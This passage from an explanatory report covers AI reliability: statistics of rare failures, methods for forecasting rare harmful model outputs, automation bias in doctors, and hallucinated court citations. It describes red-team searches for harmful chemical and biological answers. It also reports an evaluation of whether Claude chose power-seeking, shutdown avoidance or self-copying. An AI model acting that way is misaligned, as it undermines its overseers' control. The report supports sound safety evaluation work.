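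Measuring the death rate takes even longer than setting a limit on it. If deaths occur independently, the relative error of the estimate is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of deaths. To be within 20% of the true rate with 95% confidence, researchers would need to observe about (1.96/0.2)², or 96, deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same 100 cars. Cars with a fifth of the human death rate would have to drive 44 billion miles, because they would have fewer deaths per mile.

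Less severe outcomes are much easier to study. Americans reported 77 injuries per 100 million miles, so fewer than 4 million injury-free miles would show that a fleet does no worse. When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's cars had driven 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode and had 11 crashes, two with injuries. Other researchers had found this too little driving to compare injuries or deaths.

Google's project became Waymo, which by the end of June 2026 had driven about 271 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo publishes the percentage reduction in crashes compared with human drivers and the number of crashes avoided, which together imply the approximate counts below.

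| Crashes, regardless of fault | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,030 | 190 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment | 435 | 78 | 82% |
| Serious injury or worse | 58 | 3 | 95% |

Luck can't explain differences this large. Even in the most severe category, three crashes are statistically compatible with a long-run average of about 0.6 to 8.8 over the same distance, a reduction of 85% to 99% if the figure of 58 is right. Waymo produced the analysis itself, but Quartz (2026) reports that the research has been peer reviewed and that federal authorities receive the crash data.

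The figures are much less conclusive about deaths, which Waymo's headline comparison combines with serious injuries. At the average American rate from 2013, human drivers would have been involved in about three deaths over 271 million miles. If Waymo's cars had been involved in none, the rule of three would put the upper bound at 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, almost the same as the human average. One death would raise the bound to 1.75. The comparison is only rough, because Kalra and Paddock's rate covers all roads and all vehicles, including motorcycles, while Waymo has used a benchmark of human crash rates on surface streets.

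A large fall in serious crashes makes a lower death rate likely, because most deaths happen in serious crashes. Kalra and Paddock's calculations use only deaths, so they don't account for this connection. But a rare kind of failure could add deaths without noticeably changing the number of serious crashes.

The record also applies only to the conditions in which Waymo collected it. Quartz notes that the cars drive on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance, so the figures are weak evidence of how the cars would perform on a snowy mountain pass.

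Human drivers make most of their mistakes separately, but a company can install the same faulty software update in thousands of self-driving cars overnight. If one update caused 100 deaths before anyone withdrew it, Waymo's death rate over its first 271 million miles would rise to at least 37 per 100 million, about 34 times the human average. Miles driven before the update can't rule out such a fault, because the cars didn't have it yet.

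### When one event dominates the total

A fleet-wide fault is an example of heavy-tailed severity, which can make an average taken from past failures badly misleading.

Suppose an AI agent's failures normally cost $100 each, but one in 100,000 costs $100 million. The ordinary failures contribute $100 to the true average and the disasters contribute $1,000, so the average failure costs $1,100. Now suppose the agent's owner calculates the average cost of the first 1,000 failures.

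| What the 1,000 failures include | Chance | Average cost in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| No disaster | 99% | $100 |
| One disaster | 1% | $100,100 |

In 99% of samples, every failure costs exactly $100, and the owner underestimates the average cost by a factor of 11. In the rest, the owner overestimates it by a factor of about 91. No sample of this size can give an estimate close to the true average of $1,100. The usual check on an average is to see how much the individual costs vary, but this check is misleading when every failure in the sample costs $100, because the estimate then appears to have no error.

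Real losses don't fall neatly into two sizes. Statisticians often describe heavy tails with a power law, in which the chance that a loss exceeds x is

(m/x)^α

where m is the smallest loss and α determines how quickly large losses become rare. The lower α is, the more the biggest events matter.

| α | Share of the total loss from the worst 1% of failures | Extra data needed to halve the typical error in the average |
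|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 4 times as much |
| 1.5 | 22% | 8 times as much |
| 1.1 | 66% | About 2,000 times as much |

When α is 1 or less, the power law has no finite average, and the sample average tends to keep rising as data accumulate. Counts of AI incidents don't show which row applies, because they don't include severity.

Pan and colleagues recommend that benchmarks report severity and the tail of the distribution instead of averages. A developer can also make the average easier to estimate by limiting how much damage the system can do. If the agent in the example could never lose more than $10,000, its average failure would cost $100.10, and a sample average of $100 would be off by 10 cents.

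Random tests rarely include the worst cases, so testers also search for them deliberately. They can feed a system hostile inputs, introduce errors into its data, or optimise a prompt until it produces a harmful answer. Such a search can expose a dangerous fault within hours, but it doesn't show how often the fault would appear in normal use. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) notes that these searches can find behaviour too rare to occur in practice and miss behaviour that will occur. The paper presents a method for estimating how often a behaviour will appear in use.

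### Forecasting from near misses

A normal test puts each query to a model once and records whether the answer was harmful. But a model's answers to the same query vary, so one safe answer doesn't show how likely a harmful one was. One query might produce a harmful answer once in 50 tries, and another once in a billion. Jones and colleagues call this chance the query's elicitation probability. By measuring it for every query in a test, they can see how close the model came to failing even if every answer was safe.

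Most of the danger in a large deployment often comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. A million users will send some that are worse than anything in a test of 1,000. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, suggests how the worst values should grow. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

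ψ = −ln(−ln p)

and assume that the highest scores follow the tail of a Gumbel distribution, a standard model for extremes. If so, the score that one query in n exceeds lies on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of n. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the size of the deployment.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the top 1% have elicitation probabilities of at least one in a million (10^−6), and the top 0.1% of at least one in 10,000 (10^−4). Testing ten times as many queries then reduced the size of the exponent from 6 to 4, or by a third. On a straight line, each further tenfold increase in queries reduces it by a third of what remains.

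| Rarity of the query | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |

The developer has probably not seen a single harmful answer in testing, but should expect the worst of 100,000 real queries to produce one about once in 60 tries.

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. For each of 19 substances, an AI model wrote 100,000 queries. The researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them, all of which are now old. They usually measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence because this takes less computation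 than generating thousands of answers.

The forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. When the researchers used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, this rose to 86%. The Gumbel method underestimated the risk in 34% of forecasts, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell-shaped curve to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give developers false reassurance. An unbiased method would underestimate about half the time, so the Gumbel method tends to overestimate the risk.

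The average forecast error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. A developer who relied on one forecast could not easily tell whether it was one of these.

Jones and colleagues also forecast, with similar accuracy, the chance that at least one answer in a whole deployment would be harmful. This chance can be high even if each query is unlikely to produce a harmful answer. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 20,000 chance of producing one, the chance of at least one harmful answer is over 99%.

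Two further experiments came closer to realistic use. In one, the researchers sampled at least 100 complete answers to each query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. In the other, they asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere, using 100,000 different sets of standing instructions. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average. The average error was 14 points when no instructions in the test sample had made the model favour the bad choice, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

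None of these forecasts reached beyond a thousand times the size of the test. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend to deployments with billions of queries, but checking this would mean running billions of queries. They also fit the line to only ten points, so a slightly different test sample can change the forecast considerably.

### Splitting a rare event into common ones

Statisticians can also estimate a rare event's probability by breaking it into stages. Suppose an event has a probability of one in a billion. Someone who samples at random needs about 3 billion tries for a 95% chance of seeing it once. But if the event requires passing nine stages in order, and a tenth of the cases that reach each stage pass it, a researcher can estimate each pass rate from a few hundred cases and multiply the rates together.

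Multilevel splitting estimates the probability of a rare event. A computer generates random cases, scores how close each comes to the event, and discards those below a threshold. It then copies the remaining cases, changes the copies slightly at random, and repeats the process with a higher threshold. The estimate is the product of the fractions of cases kept in each round.

Text is difficult to use in this way because changing one word can completely change a sentence's meaning. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) instead change the model's activations, the internal numbers it calculates just before choosing its next token. They estimate how likely a model is to choose a particular token after random input. They score each case by how far that token is ahead of or behind the strongest alternative. The model chooses the token when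 this margin reaches zero.

They also had to decide how to grade an estimate of a tiny probability. Squared error, the basis of the Brier score, works badly here. If the true probability is one in a million, an estimate of ten in a million has 81 times the squared error of an estimate of zero, although zero is the more dangerous mistake. An alternative called the Itakura–Saito loss depends on the ratio of the true probability q to the estimate p:

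loss = q/p − ln(q/p) − 1

The loss is 1.4 for a tenfold overestimate and 6.7 for a tenfold underestimate. Like the Brier score, it is a proper scoring rule, so an honest estimate has the best expected score. But the loss is infinite for an estimate of zero, which makes it impossible to compare methods that sometimes return zero. Parulekar and Liu add a small constant to keep the loss finite, and a setting that controls how much more it penalizes an underestimate than an overestimate.

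The tests of splitting covered events with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Methods that searched for suitable input text often found none and returned zero for the rarest events. An existing method that, like splitting, uses activations avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. Splitting did better than this method on two of the three models and tied on the third when overestimates and underestimates were treated as about equally bad. When underestimates were treated as much worse, the existing method did better because it tended to overestimate. A developer therefore has to decide how bad each kind of mistake would be before choosing a method.

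The experiments were much simpler than tests of a commercial chatbot would be. The models had one, two or four layers, the inputs were unrelated tokens, and each "failure" was the choice of a single token. Splitting may also yield activations that no real text could produce. The true values were uncertain too, because they came from 4.3 billion random inputs, in which a one-in-a-billion event would occur only about four times.

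Liu and colleagues apply a similar idea to complete answers. Their method, weighted ensemble sampling, starts many answers to the same prompt and pauses them at intervals. It sorts the unfinished answers into groups by how likely they seem to become harmful, then copies answers in the small groups and drops some from the large ones. Every answer carries a weight, so each group's total probability stays the same.

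Suppose there are 100 unfinished answers, each with a weight of 1%. Two look worrying and the other 98 look ordinary. The method replaces all 100 with 50 of each kind.

| Group | Answers before | Answers after | Total weight | Weight of each answer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98 | 50 | 98% | 1.96% |
| Worrying | 2 | 50 | 2% | 0.04% |

If five of the worrying answers and none of the ordinary ones are harmful, the estimated probability is 5 × 0.04%, or 0.2%. Sampling 100 answers directly would usually have found no harmful ones.

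Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased (correct on average over many runs) no matter how the method sorts the answers. A single run can still be far off. When they sorted answers at random, 91% of runs gave an estimate of zero. The best results came from using the model's internal representations early in an answer, when it is hard to tell from the text whether the answer will be harmful, and a harm classifier's score later.

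In one experiment, a very small model wrote stories that occasionally turned toxic. About a million direct samples put the probability at 1.24 in 100,000. Weighted ensemble sampling used 14,336 samples per run, and with one of the best ways of sorting, the average of 40 runs was within 1% of that figure. The 1% agreement overstates the method's precision, because the direct estimate rests on about 13 toxic stories, with a standard error of about 28%, and the individual runs varied by more than the probability they were estimating. The method needed about half as many samples as direct sampling for the same precision, which is useful but not enough to make one in a billion events practical to estimate.

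Liu and colleagues also tested larger models on requests that safety training should make them refuse. For Llama-3.1-8B, their estimates of the failure probability on three kinds of request differed from the results of direct sampling by 14% to 26%, less than the estimates from two rival methods did. But the probabilities ranged from 0.25% to 3.8%, so these failures were not especially rare.

Weighted ensemble sampling has a more distinctive advantage when the definition of a failure changes. After generating the stories, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold so that more stories counted as toxic, and reused the same samples. At the lowest threshold, the two competing methods were off by about 60%, while the versions of weighted ensemble sampling that used internal representations were off by 1% to 2%. The competing methods are designed to generate stories that fit the original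 definition, so they produce too few that are toxic only under the new one.

### Failures that nobody named

Reusing samples helps only after someone has thought of the new definition. Jones and colleagues searched for particular sentences and keywords, Parulekar and Liu for particular tokens, and Liu and colleagues for high scores from a harm classifier. A hospital could use such methods to estimate how often its software omits a penicillin allergy from a patient's summary, but only if it had already thought of that failure and written a program to detect it. A low estimate for that failure would be no evidence that the failures in Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category are also rare.

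The classifier used to detect harmful answers also has to be more reliable than the system it examines. Suppose a harmful answer occurs once in 100,000 responses and the classifier wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000. About ten of every eleven flagged answers will be harmless, and the estimated rate of harmful answers will be about 11 times too high. If the classifier misses every harmful answer of one kind, more sampling won't reveal them.

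All three methods also require test inputs that resemble real ones. Jones and colleagues drew their test and deployment queries from the same source, which removed any distribution shift. Real users find new uses for a model after its release, and attackers change their approach when one fails. An attacker who finds the worst query can send it repeatedly, so a forecast that treats queries as random draws will underestimate the danger.

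Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to measure elicitation probabilities after release, using queries from real users. Developers could then see the highest values rising and intervene before a harmful answer becomes likely. This would catch gradual changes in how people use a model much better than a test before release. It would give less warning of a sudden attack, and it would track only the behaviours developers had chosen to measure.

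## Why people trust AI output more than its record warrants

Many organisations rely on a person to catch the errors that testing misses. A doctor reads the AI's suggested diagnosis before treating the patient, and a lawyer reads an AI-written draft before filing it. This works only if the reviewer notices when the AI is wrong and is willing to overrule it.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgment or contrary evidence. Researchers first described it in aviation and later documented it among doctors who use decision software, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?* It leads to errors of commission, in which someone acts on bad advice, and errors of omission, in which someone overlooks a problem because the machine gave no warning. For example, a doctor who relies on sepsis alerts may treat a patient who doesn't have sepsis after a false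 alarm, or miss one who does because no alarm appeared.

### Following wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms. They were shown suggested ratings, which they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

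| Radiologists | Mammograms rated correctly when the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group misread more than half of the mammograms for which the AI's suggestion was wrong. Ten correct suggestions were too few to justify much trust in it.

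The table compares good advice with bad advice, so it doesn't show how the radiologists would have done without advice. Another review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, describes a simulated diagnostic study in which incorrect AI recommendations made 223 healthcare professionals significantly less accurate than they were without AI recommendations.

Training in how language models fail doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

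The doctors with error-free advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. Consulting the model was optional, and about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no group without AI and no group without training, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none or how much the training helped.

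### Answering instead of admitting ignorance

Following a good adviser is usually sensible. If a doctor is right 80% of the time alone and the software is right 95% of the time, copying the software every time raises the doctor's accuracy to 95%, even though the doctor repeats all of its mistakes. In experiments that plant errors in half of the advice, people may therefore score badly for following advice, a habit that works well with more accurate software.

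In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) chose questions that a language model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong, so that following its answers could not be a good strategy. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle. They could decline to answer any question, and some could also see the model's answers.

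In one experiment with 310 people, those without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, compared with 3% for those with AI. In the later experiments, when no money was at stake, the share of correct answers fell from 27.5% without AI to 9.2% with it. In the one experiment that measured confidence, it rose from 29.6 to 75.9 on a 100-point scale.

In another experiment, with 843 people, some participants earned 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining. This is the same as scoring a model with a confidence target of 0.5. The shares of wrong answers below are what remains after subtracting the shares of correct and declined answers.

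| Condition | Correct | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money | 28% | 32% | 40% |
| AI, no money | 11% | 2% | 87% |
| No AI, money | 27% | 41% | 32% |
| AI, money | 16% | 8% | 76% |

The AI's answers replaced many correct answers that people would otherwise have given, as well as "I don't know." Participants with money at stake did a little better, consulting the AI on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3 and answering more of them correctly. Even so, those with AI would have lost an average of about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with 3 cents for those without it.

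In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, like the summaries above search results. When no money was at stake, the share of questions people declined fell from 35% to 1%.

These results come from a deliberately bad adviser. Marcoccia and colleagues didn't test whether an AI that is usually right would reduce "I don't know" answers as much, though leading models often answered most of the film questions correctly. The payments were also tiny compared with what a doctor or lawyer risks.

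### When errors become rare

Improving a system can make its reviewers less attentive. Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Engineers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then ask a person to watch the machine for rare faults, which people do badly. Bainbridge cited research showing that even motivated people lose concentration after about half an hour of watching a display on which very little happens. Operators who rarely do the task themselves also lose the skill they need to take over.

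Psychologists call the loss of attention "complacency." In a 2010 review of the experiments, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found that it occurs mainly when people have other tasks competing for their attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice doesn't cure it.

Whether a more accurate system lets more errors through depends on two quantities:

undetected errors per case = error rate × share of errors the reviewer misses

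The first quantity falls as the system improves, while the second may rise. Suppose a reviewer checks 10,000 insurance decisions a year. The old system gets 5% of them wrong, and the reviewer misses one error in 20. The company then buys a new system that gets 1% wrong.

| System and reviewer | Errors | Share missed | Undetected errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system, attentive reviewer | 500 | 5% | 25 |
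| New system, slightly less attentive reviewer | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| New system, complacent reviewer | 100 | 40% | 40 |
| New system, no reviewer | 100 | 100% | 100 |
| System with a 0.1% error rate, no reviewer | 10 | 100% | 10 |

The new system lets more errors through only if the share of errors the reviewer misses grows by a larger factor than the error rate shrinks. In this example, the reviewer would have to miss more than 25% of the new system's errors. The danger is greatest where the old review worked well, because if the reviewer already missed at least 20% of the old system's errors, the new system could not let more through even if the reviewer stopped checking.

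People who review AI output may become less careful as errors become rarer, but perhaps not enough to cancel out the improvement. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search for objects in images resembling X-rayed luggage. When half of the images contained one, people missed 7% of them. When only 1% did, they missed 30%. The share missed rose about fourfold, but the objects were 50 times rarer, so the number missed per 100 images fell from 3.5 to 0.3.

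A more accurate system can still cause more harm in total. If the insurer in the example responds by automating ten times as many decisions, the slightly less attentive reviewer would let through 200 errors a year instead of 25. The remaining errors may also be more serious or harder to spot. A reviewer who used to catch obvious nonsense could be just as attentive as before and still miss most of the plausible mistakes that are left.

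### Fluent answers and impressive feats

Someone reading an AI's answer on an unfamiliar subject has little to judge it by except how it is written. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much information about a model's confidence fails to reach the reader. They showed 301 people answers and explanations from three language models and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. They then compared these estimates with the models' internal confidence, calculated from the probabilities the models gave to possible answers.

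The comparison used AUROC, the measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

| Model | AUROC of the model's internal confidence | AUROC of readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Readers did little better than chance at telling which of the models' answers were right, although the models' internal numbers contained useful information about this. On the multiple-choice questions, readers also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy.

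In a second set of experiments, Steyvers and colleagues changed the wording and length of the explanations. Readers were least confident in answers that began "I am not sure", more confident in those that began "I am somewhat sure", and most confident in those that began "I am sure". They also trusted longer explanations more, but the extra text didn't help them recognise mistakes. The AUROC of their estimates was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the answer and a statement of the model's confidence.

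When the wording matched the model's internal confidence, readers gave better calibrated estimates of how likely an answer was to be right, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers simulated this by keeping only the responses in which wording and confidence matched. But the matched wording didn't make the readers' own answers to the questions more accurate. They could recognise that an answer was doubtful but didn't know enough to replace it. Such a warning is more useful to someone who can look up the answer or ask an expert.

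The three models are old, and the researchers chose questions that the models often got wrong. They found that people treat length and confident wording as signs of knowledge. This finding is more lasting because it depends on readers rather than on a particular model.

People also judge a system's general ability from its most impressive results. This is reasonable with humans, because somebody who can prove a new theorem can almost certainly count coffee mugs. It is unreliable with AI, as the models that failed Google DeepMind's mug question show. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan collected about 19,000 examples of how people revised their expectations of a model after seeing it answer a question. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models could do worse than less capable ones on the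 questions people chose to give them, because good answers had encouraged people to rely on the models for questions they answered badly.

### Invented cases in court

Court filings are a useful test of how well professionals check AI output, because lawyers must verify what they file and the other side has a strong reason to look for mistakes. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers representing an injured passenger used ChatGPT for research and filed a brief that cited at least six nonexistent decisions. When the judge and the airline's lawyers questioned the cases, the passenger's lawyers submitted copies of the supposed decisions, which ChatGPT had also generated. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000.

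Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public database of such decisions. It generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, so it omits errors that nobody noticed or that no judge addressed in a decision. The database listed 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. By 23 November the total was 2,334, according to Robert (2026) in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. The software vendor Vaquill (2026) reports that 1,492 of the 2,184 cases listed on 10 October were in the United States.

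The number of new cases seems to be falling. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third, and 117 for the fourth up to late November. At that pace, the quarter would end with about 200, although Charlotin may find more. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better AI models and tools, and doesn't think there are "that many cases, all things considered".

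That view is plausible given the size of the court system. American federal courts alone had 633,000 civil cases pending in 2025, according to Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* But nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI, so the database can't provide an error rate.

The decline could also be partly because errors have become harder to detect. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) cites a federal appeals court's observation in February that the errors are now often false quotations or misstatements of law, which a quick search for the case won't expose. Princeton CITP adds that newer models produce more citations per document and cite more obscure cases, which take longer to check.

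### Why the duty to check was not enough

Lawyers had a duty to check their filings long before ChatGPT. A speaker quoted by the ABA Journal said that candour and competence require lawyers to verify all the information they submit to a court. The lawyers in *Mata* broke this existing rule, and other lawyers broke it later, after punishments for doing so had been widely reported.

One reason is that checking uses up the time the AI saved. If a brief has 30 citations and each takes ten minutes to read and compare, a proper check takes five hours. A lawyer who suspects nothing may see little reason to spend that time, and automation bias makes suspicion less likely. A lawyer with a duty to check may also lack the means. The lawyers in *Mata* said their research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases.

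A bad check can also falsely reassure people, especially when the checker shares the original system's errors. An extreme example is asking ChatGPT for the text of a case it has invented. Specialist legal tools that search a database before answering still hallucinate. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues that found rates of 17% to 33% for such tools.

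Punishments have become harsher. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that one court ordered two lawyers to pay more than $110,000 for 15 nonexistent cases and eight invented quotations. In June 2026 a federal appeals court suspended a lawyer for six months over a brief with AI hallucinations and false statements about the use of AI. The Board of Immigration Appeals extended the suspension to immigration courts in *Matter of Mike Singh SETHI, Attorney* (2026).

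The harshest penalties often involve dishonesty after the mistake. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) describes a Cleveland lawyer, Arleesha Wilson, who cited four nonexistent cases in a federal lawsuit. When the court asked for copies, Wilson submitted 1,395 pages that didn't include them, and at a later hearing produced three different cases before admitting to using AI. The federal court imposed a $7,500 penalty, and on 24 November 2026 Ohio's Supreme Court suspended Wilson indefinitely for this and for neglecting other clients. These penalties may discourage lying about a mistake more than they encourage checking, because a lawyer who trusts the citations doesn't expect to have a mistake to explain.

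Institutions with explicit rules have had the same problem. In England, a senior prosecutor relied on a nonexistent Court of Appeal decision to defend prosecuting a child. EconoTimes' *UK High Court Dismisses Challenge After CPS Record Cites Nonexistent Case* (2026) says an AI-generated search summary may have supplied the reference, and that the mistake didn't affect the outcome. The prosecution service told reporters that its staff must always check AI results, according to *Прецедент, якого не існує* (roughly, "The precedent that does not exist") in the Ukrainian legal newspaper Закон і Бізнес (2026). If the reference did come from a search summary, the prosecutor may not have thought of it as AI output that needed checking.

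Consultants have made similar mistakes. Voss reports that Deloitte Australia charged the government about AU$440,000 for a report containing invented references and a fabricated court quotation, and issued a partial refund in October 2025. Christopher Rudge, a University of Sydney academic, noticed the errors after the government had published the report. One reference credited a colleague of his with a book that didn't exist. A reader who didn't know the colleague's work would have had little reason to doubt the reference, since it looked like any other. The firm's name may also have discouraged doubt, because clients expect a large consultancy to check its sources.

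### Rejecting good advice

People can also trust machines too little. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named this "algorithm aversion". In their experiments, people could bet on forecasts from a statistical model or from a human. Those who had watched the model make mistakes were less willing to bet on it, even when they had also seen it outperform the human. They lost confidence in the model more quickly than in a person who made similar mistakes.

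Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found in 2019 that people often gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm. Other studies have found an aversion to algorithms. The results may differ because participants in the 2019 study generally hadn't seen the algorithm fail. Someone may trust an AI system too much before its first visible mistake and too little afterwards.

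Doctors sometimes gain little from a capable model. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo et al., 2024) reports a randomised trial in which some doctors could use a language model as well as their usual resources. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the trial had 50 participants, and doctors with the model had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

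The doctors who had the model gained only about 2 of a possible 16 points. Some may have rejected correct advice because of algorithm aversion, but the doctors may also have asked less useful questions than the researchers, who wrote the prompts for the model's solo test.

Overruling a model helps only if the person is more likely than the model to be right on that question. In multiple-choice experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, when participants changed the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Most participants weren't experts, so specialists might have done better.

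People also have trouble telling whether advice has helped them. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* tested 185 medical students before and after they used AI. Accuracy improved for 65 and worsened for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than the other students did, so a high rating didn't show whether the AI had made a student more or less accurate.

### What improves reliance

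Explanations are an obvious remedy for misplaced trust, since they might help a doctor find mistakes in the AI's reasoning. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 101 American radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and images. Some worked without AI, and the others saw GPT-4 output in one of three formats. The last column below covers cases in which GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong.

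| Format | Gain in accuracy over no AI | How often radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 5.0 points (not statistically significant) | 30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood | 2.5 points (not statistically significant) | 80.0% for the top diagnosis |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors find and correct the model's errors. The last column doesn't support this conclusion well, because radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw almost no explanation. Part of the gain may have come from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases with step-by-step reasoning and 75% without it. The reasoning still had an advantage in an analysis that adjusted for the model's accuracy,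 but the advantage disappeared when the researchers looked only at cases in which the advice was right in every format or wrong in every format.

*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that biased answers from a model tended to leave doctors' diagnoses of rare blood diseases unchanged or make them worse, and that showing doctors the model's reasoning didn't reduce the effect. Similarly, in the radiology experiment, radiologists followed a wrong top diagnosis far more often when they were shown five diagnoses, although listing alternatives is standard medical practice and might be expected to make doctors think more widely.

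Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos found in 2021 that making people work out their own answer first, or delaying the AI's suggestion, can reduce over-reliance more than simple explanations do. These measures are called cognitive forcing functions. Participants liked the most effective versions least, which makes it hard to persuade people to use them. Marcoccia and colleagues cite earlier research finding that holding people accountable for accuracy can also reduce over-reliance. In their own final experiment, small payments raised the share of correct answers from 7% to 14% among people who saw the AI's advice, still below the 27% among people without AI.

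The best recent evidence on confidence displays comes from *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial with 72 doctors who had received AI training. The doctors diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the researchers planted serious errors in three of the recommendations. Half of the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a confidence percentage and a red, amber or green light. The percentage was the average of ratings by three models from different families.

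Doctors who saw the display scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be anywhere from slight to substantial. The display may work less well outside the trial. The researchers inserted the errors themselves, so the rating models were not especially likely to make the same ones. The models are more likely to share a mistake that ChatGPT makes on its own, and a doctor might then see a green light next to a wrong diagnosis.

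## Deciding whether to use AI where errors are costly

A doctor who sees a red light next to an AI's diagnosis can ignore the AI and decide alone, but doctors make mistakes too. A hospital considering such software should compare the expected loss from using it with the expected loss from the realistic alternative, which may be an overworked nurse, a junior doctor or a long wait.

Suppose staff get 4% of cases wrong at an average cost of $10,000 per error, and the software gets 2% wrong at $30,000 per error. The software makes half as many errors, but its expected loss is $600 per case, compared with $400 for the staff. If it also saves $250 of staff time per case, its net cost is $50 per case lower than the staff's. This calculation doesn't determine whether saved time should offset harm to patients, although staff may use that time to prevent harm to someone else.

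### When to act and when to ask

The hospital can also let the software decide some cases and defer the rest to a person. For a given case, let p be the model's chance of being right, h the person's chance of being right, L the cost of a wrong decision, and c the cost of asking the person. Then

expected loss if the model acts = (1 − p) × L

expected loss if it defers = (1 − h) × L + c

Acting has the lower expected loss when

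p > h − c/L

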